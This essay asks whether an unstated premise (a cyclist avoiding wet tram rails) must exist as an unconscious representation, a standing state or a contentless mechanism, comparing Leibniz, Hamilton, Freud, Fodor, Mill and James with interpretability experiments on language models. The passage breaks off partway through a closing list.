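# Does an unspoken premise have to be represented? Unconscious ideas, brain processes and silent reasoning in neural networks

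## An unspoken premise and four accounts of where it is

People often act on grounds they do not state, and sometimes could not state if asked. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about what is in the mind when this happens. Some hold that the unstated ground must exist as an unconscious idea. Others hold that a mechanism containing no such idea can produce the same behaviour, and others place the ground in the person's lasting make-up. The dispute now extends to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because they can answer a two-step question without writing down the intermediate step.

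A cyclist usually rides to work along a street with tram rails. One morning she sees that it is raining and takes a street without rails. When a colleague asks why, she says only that it is raining. Rain falls on both streets, so her answer is a reason to prefer one of them only if we add that wet tram rails are slippery. This is an unspoken premise, because it would justify what she did and she does not state it.

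But an onlooker supplied the premise, and onlookers can supply the wrong one. Teschke, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Bicycling crashes on streetcar (tram) or train tracks*, studied 276 cyclists treated for injuries at Toronto hospitals and found that 87 of the crashes directly involved tracks. In 74 of those, a tyre caught in the groove beside the rail. Only 13 were slips on the rail, and just over half of the slips happened in rain, snow or fog. So a cyclist has good reason to fear the groove, wet or dry. This cyclist detours only when it rains, which better fits a premise about slippery rails, but the detour alone doesn't show which premise she relied on, or whether she relied on any.

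Suppose all the same that slippery rails had something to do with it. Where was the premise when she turned off?

The premise may have been a forgotten thought. She consciously thought of the rails for half a second, turned, and had forgotten it by the time her colleague asked. Or it may have been an unconscious representation. Something in her brain stood for the slipperiness of wet rails and helped guide her, though she was never aware of it.

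The premise may also be in a standing state, with nothing about rails going on in her at that moment. Years ago she fell, or someone warned her, and this left a lasting change in her brain that has shaped what she does on wet days ever since. On the last account, the premise is replaced by a contentless mechanism. Many wet mornings have built a link from the sight of rain to the turn of the handlebars, and nothing along that link stands for rails or slipperiness. William James gave an answer of this kind in 1890, when he argued that brain processes can play the role of a premise with no idea present.

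A standing state is easy to confuse with a contentless mechanism such as a habit, because both are lasting conditions. But only the standing state holds content about rails that could support other conclusions besides this detour. The philosopher Martin Davies has turned this idea into a formal requirement. A standing state can also give rise to an active representation, as happens whenever someone recalls a fact. The standing-state account differs from the unconscious-representation account in claiming that no such recall took place this time.

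### What would tell the accounts apart

All four accounts fit the detour equally well, but they differ over what the cyclist would do in three further situations. In the first, someone tells her the rails now have a rough coating that grips in the wet. In the second, the rails are still uncoated, and a friend asks her whether to push a pram along that street in the rain. In the third, her colleague isn't satisfied with "it's raining" and presses her for the rest of the reason.

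| Account | News of the rough coating | The friend with the pram | Pressing her for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten thought | The detour stops: next time she thinks of the rails, she thinks of the coating too | She warns the friend about the rails | She can give it if someone asks as she turns; later she may have lost it |
| Unconscious representation | The detour stops, provided the news reaches the representation | She gives a warning, if the representation can guide more than her own steering | She may be unable to give it even as she turns |
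| Standing state | The detour stops if the news alters the state, and so does anything else that depended on it | She gives a warning, because the question draws on the same state | She can often give it, because the question calls it up |
| Contentless mechanism | The detour goes on until a new habit replaces the old one | The link from rain to detour contributes nothing to her answer | She has nothing to report, and may put together a plausible reason on the spot |

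None of these tests is conclusive, because the cyclist hears about the coating consciously, and on any account she can overrule a habit by thinking about it. It would be more informative to see what she does some weeks later, on a wet morning when her mind is on something else. If she rides straight on, a bare link from rain to detour looks unlikely. If she turns off as before and then laughs at herself, the forgotten thought looks unlikely, but we still couldn't tell whether the mistake came from an unconscious representation that the news didn't change or from a mechanism with no content.

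The pram question has a different weakness. Even if she turned her handlebars purely out of habit, she knows enough about wet steel to work out some advice when her friend asks. Her advice would then show only what she can work out when asked. Her answer is more informative when combined with the news about the coating. If that news changes both her route and her advice, a single state probably lies behind both. The question can also expose a wrong guess about the premise. If she warns her friend off the street in dry weather too, she is more likely to have the groove in mind.

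Her stated reason is the weakest evidence of the three, because on every account she might say that wet rails are slippery. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. Hardly anyone has considered this, yet people would agree to it at once, presumably because it follows easily from things they already believe. So agreeing to a premise when asked doesn't show that someone was already using it. Asking her in the middle of the turn would help a little, because a conscious thought would not have had time to fade.

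### Whether the premise is conscious, sayable or represented

People arguing about such cases often conflate three questions: whether the premise is conscious, whether it is verbalisable (she could put it into words if asked), and whether anything in her represents it.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), a philosopher's study of how to read the inner workings of AI systems, distinguishes representations from mere patterns of activity. A representation stands for something, as the numeral "2" stands for the number two. Its content is the way it presents the world as being, which can be wrong. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, the psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998) say that a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. They add that the system must be able to enter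 at least one other state, for when the fact does not hold or the matter is open. A bare link from rain to detour does not meet this condition. It can grow stronger or weaker, but it has no state for "wet rails are not slippery", so it contains no representation that news of the coating could correct.

A premise also has to be a whole proposition. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". By the same reasoning, activity representing rails and activity representing wetness would not together make up the premise that wet rails are slippery. The cyclist would also have to take the proposition as true, since people can represent things they only suppose or fear.

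None of this requires consciousness. Dienes and Perner discuss subliminal perception, in which a word such as "butter" appears too briefly for people to notice it. When then asked to name milk products, people list butter more often than they otherwise would, yet they do not give the word when asked which word just flashed. Dienes and Perner suggest that people represent the kind of thing that appeared without representing that anything appeared. On the theory they draw on, knowledge counts as conscious only if a person can represent herself as having it. Philosophers disagree about whether that captures the whole of consciousness.

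Verbalisability is distinct from both. The cyclist may be able to recite, consciously and correctly, a warning about slippery rails that she read in a leaflet, yet turn her handlebars out of a habit she formed independently of it. Conversely, most people have been conscious of a smell that they could not describe.

Dienes and Perner also describe a kind of commitment that may explain why people are tempted to say the premise *must* be in her somewhere. Anyone who asserts that the present king of France is bald is committed to there being a king of France, although the sentence does not state it. The cyclist's "because it's raining" could work in the same way. By giving rain as her reason, she owes her colleague some account of why rain counts against that street, and her reason fails if the rails turn out to be safe. She can have these commitments without any state in her brain that stands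 for slippery rails. They depend on how her reasons fit together, and it takes further evidence to show that something inside her has the same content.

Whether she *believes* that wet rails are slippery is a separate question, and the answer depends on one's theory of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a long-standing division. Representationalists hold that in central cases a believer has a representation in the mind with the same content as the belief. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern in what someone does and would do, whatever is happening inside her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares dispositionalism to the way one thinks of personality, since no single mental state has to make a person extraverted. A dispositionalist could thus credit the cyclist with the belief on the evidence of the coating and the pram, without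 taking a view about her brain. "Representation" is a more useful word than "belief" for explaining what produced the detour.

The distinction between active and standing states applies to all of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous, but the judgement seldom comes to mind. When it does, he has the belief actively, or "occurrently" in the philosophers' term. The rest of the time he has it only as a standing belief. A lasting state doesn't have to be a representation that memory stores until something retrieves it. The same entry describes a chess computer whose programmers gave it many specific strategies. As a result, it almost always tries to get its queen out early. No part of the program represents that aim, and one could not quickly derive it from anything the program does represent.

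### The same question about a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes which word is likely to come next in a text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network holds a long list of numbers at each token's position. A series of layers revises the list in turn. At first the list reflects little more than the token itself, but it gradually takes in the results of further computation. After the last layer, one fixed multiplication turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

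A network has two kinds of number. The activations are the momentary values in the lists, which differ for every text. The weights are the strengths of the connections in each layer, which training adjusts over an enormous number of examples and ordinary use doesn't change. Chalmers maps the philosophers' distinction onto these, so that a network would have its active attitudes in the activations and its standing ones in the weights.

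Models can also write out intermediate steps before an answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next one. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning explicit when the model writes out its steps, and implicit when the steps stay internal and only the answer appears. It defines the two almost identically. Given an input *x*, a model that reasons explicitly first writes steps *y* and then draws its answer *a* from the probabilities π(*a* | *x*, *y*). For implicit reasoning, hidden states *h* replace *y*. But every network passes through hidden states on its way to an answer, including one that has only memorized the answer, so the formula leaves open whether any of those states stands for a missing step.

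That is the cyclist's problem again, except that the forgotten thought has no good counterpart when the model answers at once, because anything it had written would still be in the record. The other three accounts remain. For example, a model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The network may have had an active representation of a spider on the way to the answer, its weights may encode the connection without any such activation, or it may have learned a direct association between web-spinning, legs and the number eight.

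Researchers can look inside a neural network and change its activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports such an experiment on Claude, its own model. The researchers found a pattern of activation linked to the word "spider" partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6", the number of legs an ant has. This favours an active representation, at least for this prompt. By Chalmers's standard, it is evidence of a concept, but not of the full proposition that the animal that spins webs is a spider. The fact that spiders have eight legs presumably came from the weights, so explaining a single answer can require more than one of the accounts.

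The technique used in the experiment identifies patterns that, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to produce a given word now or later. It therefore looks for what is verbalisable, whether or not the model ever writes it. The full research paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares these patterns with what is consciously accessible in people, meaning available for report and reasoning, but takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience. So we can investigate whether a premise is verbalisable for a language model, and whether anything in the model represents it, without settling whether the model is conscious.

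A network can also have one of those without the other. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the verbalisable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked only to continue the passage, Claude did so in fluent Spanish. Something that did not depend on the replaced pattern was still keeping the text in Spanish. It could be another representation of the language, in a form that the model cannot readily report, or a mechanism that leads from Spanish words to more Spanish words without containing anything that stands for Spanish. The experiment doesn't show which it is, and the paper itself describes the technique as rough, since its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

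## The case for unconscious ideas

Long before the question arose for neural networks, thinkers asked whether hidden processes in people involve representations or only mechanisms. Several concluded that a mechanism alone was not enough and that there must be unconscious ideas. In the older arguments, they started from something conscious, such as a sound or a slip of the tongue, and inferred that something mental must have helped to produce it. A more recent argument starts from how beliefs cause actions.

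### The sound of the sea

*New Essays on Human Understanding* (Leibniz, 2005) is a reply to John Locke that the German philosopher wrote in about 1704. The 2005 date is for Jonathan Bennett's modernised English version. Locke denied that the mind thinks all the time, and sometimes seemed to deny that it contains anything it isn't aware of. Leibniz answered that at every moment we have countless perceptions that we don't notice, because they are too small and numerous or because they never vary.

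Leibniz's best-known example is the roar of the sea. Someone on the shore hears the roar, which is made up of the noises of single waves. She wouldn't notice one small wave breaking by itself. But if that wave had no effect on her at all, a hundred thousand like it would have no effect either, since no number of nothings adds up to something. She does hear the roar, so each wave must affect her slightly. He concludes that she perceives each wave, however faintly.

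That conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Suppose each wave adds a small amount *e* to the activity in her auditory nerve, and she hears something only when the total passes a threshold *T*. If *e* is below *T*, she can't hear a single wave, but she can hear *n* waves together once *n* × *e* exceeds *T*. Each wave then contributes to what she hears without necessarily producing a little perception of its own. The effects could add up in the nerves, as James later objected in *The Principles of Psychology*.

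Leibniz took this step because he believed that every event in the body has a counterpart in the soul, so an effect on the ear already brings a perception with it. He also believed that nature never makes leaps, so a noticeable perception has to grow out of smaller ones. And he thought that no machinery could explain perception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* reconstructs his argument for this, a visitor inside a thinking machine would observe only parts and their relations, and could never work out from these that the machine was conscious. A reader who accepts all this can't hold that the nerves alone combine the small effects. For anyone else, the example of the sea shows only that causes too small to notice can combine, and leaves open whether those causes are mental.

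Another of his observations depends less on his metaphysics. When someone points out a noise that has just stopped, we sometimes remember having had some sense of it. Whatever remained from the noise was specific enough for us to recall it as that noise. This is better evidence of content than the roar, although we may have been dimly conscious of the noise without attending to it.

The truths of logic and arithmetic are closer to unspoken premises than faint sounds are. Leibniz thought people have these truths in them from the start. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already outline Hercules, though a sculptor still has to expose the figure. The truths are then inclinations, which are standing states. But he added that some actual thinking always accompanies them, often without our noticing. So he rejected the idea that a standing state could guide someone while nothing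 corresponding to it was active.

Leibniz also didn't believe that every sensible-looking action has a premise behind it. He thought animals pass from one image to another because the two have occurred together before, and he called this only a shadow of reasoning. He said the same of people who act from custom alone. If the cyclist's detour is pure routine, he could agree that she doesn't reason from the premise that the rails are slippery. He would still insist that small perceptions help to steer her, as he thought they do when we turn left or right and the choice seems to make no difference.

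He defended these perceptions by comparing them to the tiny particles of the physics of his day. He wrote that we shouldn't reject either merely because our senses can't detect them. The comparison is a good one, but physicists had to show that their particles explained things that rival theories couldn't, and defenders of unconscious ideas have to do the same.

### From Ben Lomond to the schools of Prussia

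Sir William Hamilton, who taught logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh in the mid-nineteenth century, thought he could meet the demand with an example from his own experience. He had been thinking of Ben Lomond, a Scottish mountain, and next thought of the Prussian system of education. He could see no connection until he remembered that he had met a German at the summit on his last visit. He decided that the missing links were the German, then Germany, then Prussia, though he had not been conscious of any of them.

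The argument relies on a theory, shared by most psychologists at the time, that one thought brings up another only if an association connects them. The mountain and the Prussian schools have no association with each other, but each has one with the German. Hamilton was conscious of the mountain and then immediately of the schools. He argued that the mountain must therefore have brought up the schools by way of the German, without the thought of the German becoming conscious. He compared this to a row of touching billiard balls, in which only the ball at the far end rolls away when another ball strikes the near end.

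One great advantage of an unconscious B is that it explains why *this* thought followed, when a mountain might have led to almost anything. The explanation depends on what B is about, since the idea of a Scottish shepherd on the summit would not have led to Prussia.

Hamilton knew of a rival explanation from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, who held that in such cases the thinker is conscious of the middle thought for an instant and forgets it at once. This is the forgotten-thought account of the cyclist. Hamilton replied that memory is always in proportion to consciousness, so a thought that leaves no memory cannot have been conscious. He also argued that it was simpler to explain the association of ideas by unconscious changes in the mind, since he thought Leibniz's example had already proved that such changes have effects.

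Neither reply is decisive. Hamilton offered no measurements to support his claim that memory is proportional to consciousness. Stewart could point to skilled performers. A harpsichordist who plays slowly can attend to each movement of her fingers and recall it. As she speeds up, she gradually loses the ability to recall them, but Stewart saw no reason to think that at some speed she stops willing the movements and an unknown power takes over. He accepted that, on his theory, reading aloud requires a separate act of will for every letter, at a rate of up to two thousand letters a minute. Many readers will find more than thirty acts of will a second harder to believe than Hamilton's unconscious acts.

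The argument from economy has the same weakness as the sea example, because it treats it as proved that the unnoticed effects are mental. Hamilton also used economy to argue against the view that practised movements become mechanical. He complained that this view takes a task away from the mind, which learned it, and gives it to some obscure second agent. The complaint was more convincing when people knew so little about what nerves can do, and John Stuart Mill soon proposed that the missing link was a state of the nerves.

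Hamilton doesn't discuss a simpler possibility. If he and the German talked about schools while they were on the summit, he could have come to associate the mountain directly with the Prussian schools that day. The German would then explain how the association formed, but no idea of him would have to be present when the thought of the mountain later led to the thought of the schools.

Hamilton was uneasy about calling the missing link an idea. He thought Leibniz had chosen his words badly, because a perception or representation that nobody is conscious of seemed to him a contradiction, and he preferred the term "latent modifications" of the mind. But his example works only if the modification is about a German. Today's definitions do not require a representation to be conscious, so under them the modification is an unconscious representation.

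### Gaps in consciousness

Sigmund Freud's 1915 essay, which Reclam reissued as *Das Unbewusste* (Freud, 2016), argues that it is both necessary and legitimate to assume unconscious mental processes. Freud thought the assumption was necessary because what we are conscious of is full of gaps. Healthy people dream and make slips of the tongue, and patients have symptoms and compulsions. Everyone has ideas that seem to come from nowhere, and reaches conclusions without knowing how. Freud argued that explaining all of these requires other mental acts that we are not conscious of.

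Freud then argues that these events remain disconnected and make no sense if we insist that every mental act must be conscious, but form a connected sequence if we insert unconscious acts between them. He considers this gain in sense and connection a perfectly good reason to go beyond what we directly experience. If we can also use the assumption to influence the course of conscious processes, as he believed his treatment did, he takes that success as unassailable proof of it.

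Some of Freud's opponents said that whatever persists between conscious thoughts is physical, a trace in the body from which a thought can arise again. Freud replied that they had decided in advance that "mental" means "conscious". Nobody can refute a convention, but he thought this one was bad because it breaks up sequences that belong together and forces psychologists to abandon their subject without getting anything from physiology in return. He could not learn what a latent memory was like from anything known about chemistry or nerves, but he could describe it quite well in the terms we use for conscious thought, as an idea, a wish or a decision.

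That was a fair description of physiology in 1915. But being able to describe a process as a wish doesn't show that the process contains one. People say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, and this description predicts what the thermostat will do.

Freud defends the assumption as legitimate by appealing to how we understand other people. I see your behaviour but never your thoughts, and I attribute thoughts to you because they make your behaviour intelligible. He asks us to explain our own acts in the same way, as if they were someone else's, when we can't connect them with the rest of our mental life. He notices that this reasoning seems to give each of us a second consciousness. He rejects that conclusion, partly because a consciousness unknown to its owner hardly deserves the name, and partly because the hidden processes are so independent of one another that we would need a third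 consciousness and a fourth, perhaps without end.

The comparison is stronger for some cases than for others. I can check a guess about another person by asking her. I can't check a guess about my own hidden wish by asking myself, because by definition I'm not aware of the wish, so I have to check it some other way.

The treatment was supposed to supply it, but the same essay shows why that is difficult. Freud reports that when an analyst guesses a patient's repressed idea and tells him, the only effect at first is that the patient rejects the idea again. The repression lifts later, once the patient has overcome his resistance and the idea he was told has connected with his unconscious memory. This is a coherent account of how a representation could stay unconscious even after the patient is told its content. But a patient whose analyst had guessed wrong would also begin by rejecting the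 idea. And if a patient later accepts the idea and improves, the cause may be something else, such as his confidence in the analyst.

Freud had better evidence in hypnosis. *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (Freud, 1912) describes an experiment by the French physician Hippolyte Bernheim. The physician orders a hypnotised person to do something at a fixed time, say half an hour after waking. She wakes with no memory of the hypnosis, but when the time comes she feels an impulse to do it and does it, without knowing why. Freud argues that the real stimulus was the physician's order, and that the idea of the order must therefore have been "active and unconscious at the same time".

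The physician knows what the hidden content was because he put it there himself, whereas an analyst has to guess it from dreams and slips. But it is uncertain how much of that content was still affecting her when she acted. To do the right thing at the right time, she needed something that carried information about the act and the moment, but she didn't obviously need anything that represented the physician or the fact that he gave an order. The idea of the order could have produced her intention and then had no further effect.

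### Causes that carry content

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and elsewhere, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for inner representations from everyday explanations of behaviour, rather than from slips, hypnosis or trains of thought. We say that the cyclist turned off because she believed that wet rails are slippery and wanted to stay upright. If that is true, the belief caused the turn, and did so because of its content. A belief that wet rails are noisy would have had a different effect.

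But how can what a belief is about move anyone's arms? The rails are out in the street, and her muscles respond only to what reaches them through her nerves. Fodor took his answer from computers. A symbol in a computer has both a physical form and a meaning, and the machine responds only to the form. But a good program makes the physical steps fit the meanings, so that given symbols for true premises, it produces a symbol for a conclusion that follows from them. Fodor thought that minds must work in a similar way. Whenever a belief causes behaviour because of its content, he held, some inner item has both that content and the physical properties that do the causing. His slogan was "no intentional causation without explicit representation", where "intentional" means having to do with content. He did allow that some of a system's rules can be built in rather than explicitly represented.

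The argument is conditional. If the premise about rails caused the detour as a premise, something in the cyclist carries it. Someone who thinks the cyclist turned out of habit can accept this and still deny that the premise caused anything. So the argument also needs some evidence that the premise's content affected what the cyclist did.

The best sign of an unconscious idea is flexibility. Suppose that ten situations bear on whether the rails are slippery, such as rain, dew or a freshly hosed street, and that ten responses are sometimes appropriate, such as a detour, a slower pace or a warning to a friend. If she had to learn a separate link for every combination, she would need 10 × 10 = 100 links. If every situation instead activates one shared item, which is linked to every response, she needs only 10 + 10 = 20.

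A shared item helps most when she learns something new. With a hundred separate links, news of the rough coating would have to change every one, though she isn't using most of them when she hears it. A shared item needs only one change, so if the news alters her route and her advice together, that is strong evidence for a shared item.

A shared item could still be a simple switch, whereas a premise is a proposition with parts. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason to think that thoughts have parts, which is that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we should expect if both thoughts use the same three parts in a different order. On this view, thinking takes place in a medium with its own words and grammar, which philosophers call a language of thought. It need not be a language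 that people speak.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum renewed the case in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They describe six properties of such a medium. Its representations have separate parts, and a part keeps its identity when it moves to a different role, as "John" does in the example. The representations can attribute a property to a thing, and they can contain logical words such as "not" and "or". Many processes can draw inferences from them, and they can be abstract enough to cover things that look nothing alike. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum don't claim that a representation must have all six, but they argue that the properties occur together across psychology more often than other theories would predict.

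Part of their evidence comes from how people keep track of objects. In some experiments, a word such as "fish" appears briefly on a moving object, and a picture appears later. People respond faster to a picture of a fish if it appears on the object that carried the word. The word and the picture look nothing alike, so what people retained about that object must have been fairly abstract.

Animals without language provide other evidence. In one test, an experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups and then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a treat, while each of the remaining two has only an even chance. An animal that just avoided the empty cup would choose the other cup in that pair about a third of the time. Baboons choose it more often than that, as if they reasoned "this one or that one; not this one; so that one". But an animal could make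 the same choice by tracking only how likely each cup was to hold food, so the result is better evidence that baboons represent how the cups are related than that they have a symbol for "or".

The evidence about automatic likes and dislikes is the most relevant to the cyclist. One new fact can sometimes reverse them, for instance when people learn that a man who broke into a house was rescuing children from a fire. Psychologists long explained these likes and dislikes as associations that build up through repetition, but a mere association shouldn't change so quickly when someone hears a reason.

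Ned Block replied in the commentary *Perception Is Iconic, Perceptual Working Memory Is Discursive* (2023) that the evidence about tracked objects concerns what people hold in memory for a moment after seeing something. He thinks perception itself represents things more like a picture, without separate parts for subject and property. If he is right, the language of thought covers less of the mind than its defenders claim. Block doesn't deny that perception has content, but his objection about its form matters for unspoken premises, because a picture of wet rails doesn't by itself assert that they are slippery.

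### When a premise fits

All these arguments are inferences to the best explanation. In each, a person behaves *as if* a certain idea were in her, and the conclusion is that it probably is. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because other things could produce the same behaviour. The strength of each argument therefore depends on how plausible the other explanations are.

A little probability makes this precise. Let *U* be the hypothesis that an unconscious idea is at work, *R* a rival, and *B* the behaviour. Then

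P(*U* | *B*) / P(*R* | *B*) = [P(*B* | *U*) / P(*B* | *R*)] × [P(*U*) / P(*R*)].

The first fraction on the right is the probability of the behaviour if she has an unconscious idea, divided by its probability if she has only a habit. If both make the detour almost certain, the fraction is about 1, and watching her make the detour every wet day for a year doesn't favour either hypothesis. Now suppose that some weeks after the news of the coating, she absent-mindedly rides straight on. If an updated idea would lead to this eight times in ten and an old habit only once in ten, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the idea by eight. These numbers are invented, but they show why a change in her behaviour after new information supports the idea more than any number of detours that both hypotheses predict equally well.

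*Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias* (Johnson, 2023) distinguishes two ways a claim of unconscious content can fail. First, the state may have been conscious but unreported, because people are often cautious about reporting faint experiences. This is a modern form of Stewart's objection to Hamilton, and it also applies to hypnosis, since a person who says she remembers no order may remember more than she admits. Second, the state may carry no content of the relevant kind. Johnson points out that the angle of a rock's shadow carries information about the time of day, but nobody thinks the rock has a mind.

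An onlooker can also name the wrong idea, as with the rail and the groove. Hamilton chose the German because he happened to remember him, but another memory of the same trip might have connected the mountain with Prussia just as well. Freud's analyst risks the same mistake with every interpretation.

Mistakes can narrow the choice, because a false premise should lead to a particular kind of error. Johnson gives an example from vision. To judge an object's real colour, the visual system has to allow for the colour of the light. If a scene seems to be evenly lit by blue light, but the blue light misses a white berry, the visual system subtracts blue that was never there and the berry looks yellower than it is. Scientists infer from illusions like this that vision relies on an assumption that the light is even, which most people have never thought about. Yet a circuit that always subtracts the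 colour of the surroundings would make the same mistake, and it wouldn't need a state that represents the light as even.

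## The case for brain processes without ideas

Mill soon offered two explanations of why Ben Lomond made Hamilton think of Prussian schools, and neither needed unconscious ideas. They appear in *Sir William Hamilton's Doctrine of Unconscious Mental Modifications*, a chapter of his 1865 book attacking Hamilton's philosophy. Hamilton may have thought consciously of the German for an instant and immediately forgotten it, as Stewart had said of similar cases. Or the thought of the mountain may have started a series of changes in Hamilton's nerves that ended in the thought of the schools, with no thought of the German in between.

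The second explanation builds on a theory that Mill described in *A System of Logic* and credited to many eminent physiologists. On that theory, a state of the brain or nerves comes before every thought, and associations connect these bodily states rather than the thoughts themselves. Let N1, N2 and N3 be the nerve states that go with the mountain, the German and the schools. Normally N1 leads to N2 and N2 leads to N3, and each brings its own thought. Explaining Hamilton's case requires only the further assumption that N2 can sometimes lead to N3 without bringing its thought.

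This account keeps the main advantage of Hamilton's theory, which is that it explains why the schools came to mind and not something else. But it makes N2 as specific to the German as Hamilton's unconscious idea was. Mill had moved the link from the mind to the nerves without settling whether the linking nerve state represents the German.

The English physiologist William Carpenter called such activity "unconscious cerebration". In *Of Unconscious Cerebration*, a chapter of his *Principles of Mental Physiology* (1874), he described much of our reasoning and imagination as reflex action of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. He thought the cerebrum could work on what the senses supply and reach the sort of result that deliberate thought might have reached, while the person became aware only of the result. He compared this to a familiar walk, where we set off on purpose and then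 our legs and eyes keep us on the route while we attend to something else. Carpenter didn't think the whole mind worked like this, and in *The power of the will over mental action* he credited the will with saving us from being "mere thinking Automata".

Carpenter presented unconscious cerebration as Leibniz and Hamilton's doctrine in the language of physiology. So his phrase can mean either that the brain produces the results of thought without any thought taking place, or that unconscious thought takes place and the phrase describes it in physiological terms. James complained in a footnote that writers on the subject seemed to mean sometimes one and sometimes the other.

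### James's ten proofs

In the sixth chapter of *The Principles of Psychology*, James lists ten supposed proofs that unconscious mental states exist and answers each. Readers usually remember his answer that a brain process produced the result without any idea, but almost as often he answers that the idea was conscious and then forgotten.

James attributed several of the most striking cases to forgetting alone. People go to bed with a problem and wake with the solution, or wake at exactly the hour they had decided on. Some patients, during an epileptic attack, eat dinner in a restaurant and pay for it, and remember nothing afterwards. James held that these people were conscious at the time and lost the memory. His evidence was that a hypnotised person who would normally remember nothing may remember everything if told during the trance that he will. This is good evidence about trances but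 much weaker evidence about problems solved overnight, because James cites nobody who recovered the memory of working on one in their sleep.

He treated practised skills in a similar way. The performer may forget each conscious movement at once, as Stewart had argued, or her consciousness of it may have split off from the rest of her mind. Because the upper brain takes part in habitual acts, he even rejected the claim that they happen without consciousness. At least in this chapter, he would not have attributed the cyclist's routine turn to an unconscious mechanism.

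James answered other proofs of unconscious ideas by appealing to the brain. He compared Leibniz's waves to ounces on a balance that moves only under a full pound. Some writers believed that musical harmony pleases us because the mind unconsciously counts vibrations and enjoys their simple ratios. James replied that the brain process these ratios produce may be pleasant in itself, without any counting. He also attributed instinct to the mechanical action of the nervous system, and many judgments of size and distance to association in the brain.

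The third proof James considers is Hamilton's argument in general form. We think of A and then of C. B is the natural link between them, but we aren't conscious of having thought of it, so it must have affected our thinking unconsciously. James replies with Mill's two alternatives. Either B was conscious and we forgot it the next instant, or "its brain-tract alone was adequate to do the whole work" of joining A to C. On the second alternative, the brain still has a tract that belongs to B, and that tract is active.

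### Good inferences from premises we cannot state

The seventh proof applies most directly to unspoken premises. James's imagined opponent argues that every hour we make judgments and act in ways we can't explicitly justify, though they follow from certain premises. A child who has never heard the axiom that two things equal to a third are equal to each other still applies it to particular things without error. An uneducated man relies on the rule that whatever is true of a whole class is true of each member, but could not understand the rule stated in the abstract.

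The opponent also quotes an article on education. If you are asked whether the door you open most often opens to the right or the left, you may hesitate, yet your hand never goes to the wrong side. People also avoid walking into walls, but not because they once consciously thought that running into solid matter hurts. Most of our knowledge is only potential at any moment, and we act on all of it though very little comes to mind. The opponent concludes that we must have an immense number of unconscious ideas that constantly influence our conscious thinking.

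James answers that "there are all kinds of short-cuts in the brain". A brain process too weak to produce an idea distinct enough to be a premise may still help cause the process that goes with the conclusion. His example is recognising a friend by his voice. A voice contains overtones, fainter and higher tones that sound with the main one and give it its character. One overtone may help call up the friend's name, even though James has never noticed it and couldn't tell whether it was there while his friend was speaking. He says the overtone doesn't produce the kind of brain process in him that would go with an idea of it.

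James then extends this to everything we learn. Learning a subject changes the brain, so it can no longer react to things exactly as it did before. The change may make us tend to act, with no idea present, much as we would if we were consciously thinking about the subject. It also explains how we can recall the subject at will. James calls such a change a "predisposition", a term he borrows from the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, and insists that it is "only a particular collocation of the molecules in certain tracts of the brain", not an unconscious idea.

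On James's account, the cyclist's fall years ago changed her brain, and on wet mornings that change makes her turn down the other street. He uses the same change to explain what she can recall, which a bare link from rain to steering couldn't explain. The predisposition he describes is therefore closer to a standing state than to the contentless mechanism it sounds like, though he refuses to call it an idea.

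The word "only" in James's phrase is also misleading. A printed warning about slippery rails is only an arrangement of ink on paper, but it is still about rails. Every lasting change in the brain is an arrangement of molecules, so describing a change that way doesn't tell us whether it has content.

### An idea exists only as someone feels it

James thought the tenth proof less obviously inadequate than the others. We sometimes discover that we have been in love for weeks without knowing it, or that we did something out of jealousy. We also discover new elements in familiar sensations. Most people hear the difference between B and P all their lives before learning that B adds a sound from the larynx. The argument is that they must have been hearing that sound all along, since they used it to tell the letters apart, so the same idea of it must exist first unconsciously and then consciously.

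James replies that these are two different states about one thing. Someone who hears B as a simple sound is in one state, and someone who picks out the larynx's contribution is in another. The two feel so different that he cannot believe similar brain processes produce them. The second is a new state rather than a clearer version of the first. Likewise, the man who discovers that he has been in love names feelings that were fully conscious all along.

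This reply rests on James's principle that an idea exists only as "a certain way of being felt" at the moment it is present. On his view, an idea that isn't fully conscious doesn't exist. Something else takes its place, perhaps another conscious idea or a physical process in the brain.

The reply is a useful warning about what people say when questioned. If her colleague presses the cyclist and she answers that wet rails are slippery, she may be having a new thought, not the state that made her turn the handlebars. But the earlier state could still have had the same content, just as two copies of a newspaper have the same text. James allows that an earlier and a later state can be alike in their "cognitive or representative function", and he objects only to treating them as the same state.

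### Three things that "no unconscious idea" could mean

James's conclusion that there was no unconscious idea could mean any of three things about the cyclist:

- She was not conscious of the premise that wet rails are slippery.
- No separate state in her brain corresponded to that premise.
- Nothing in her brain had any content about slippery rails.

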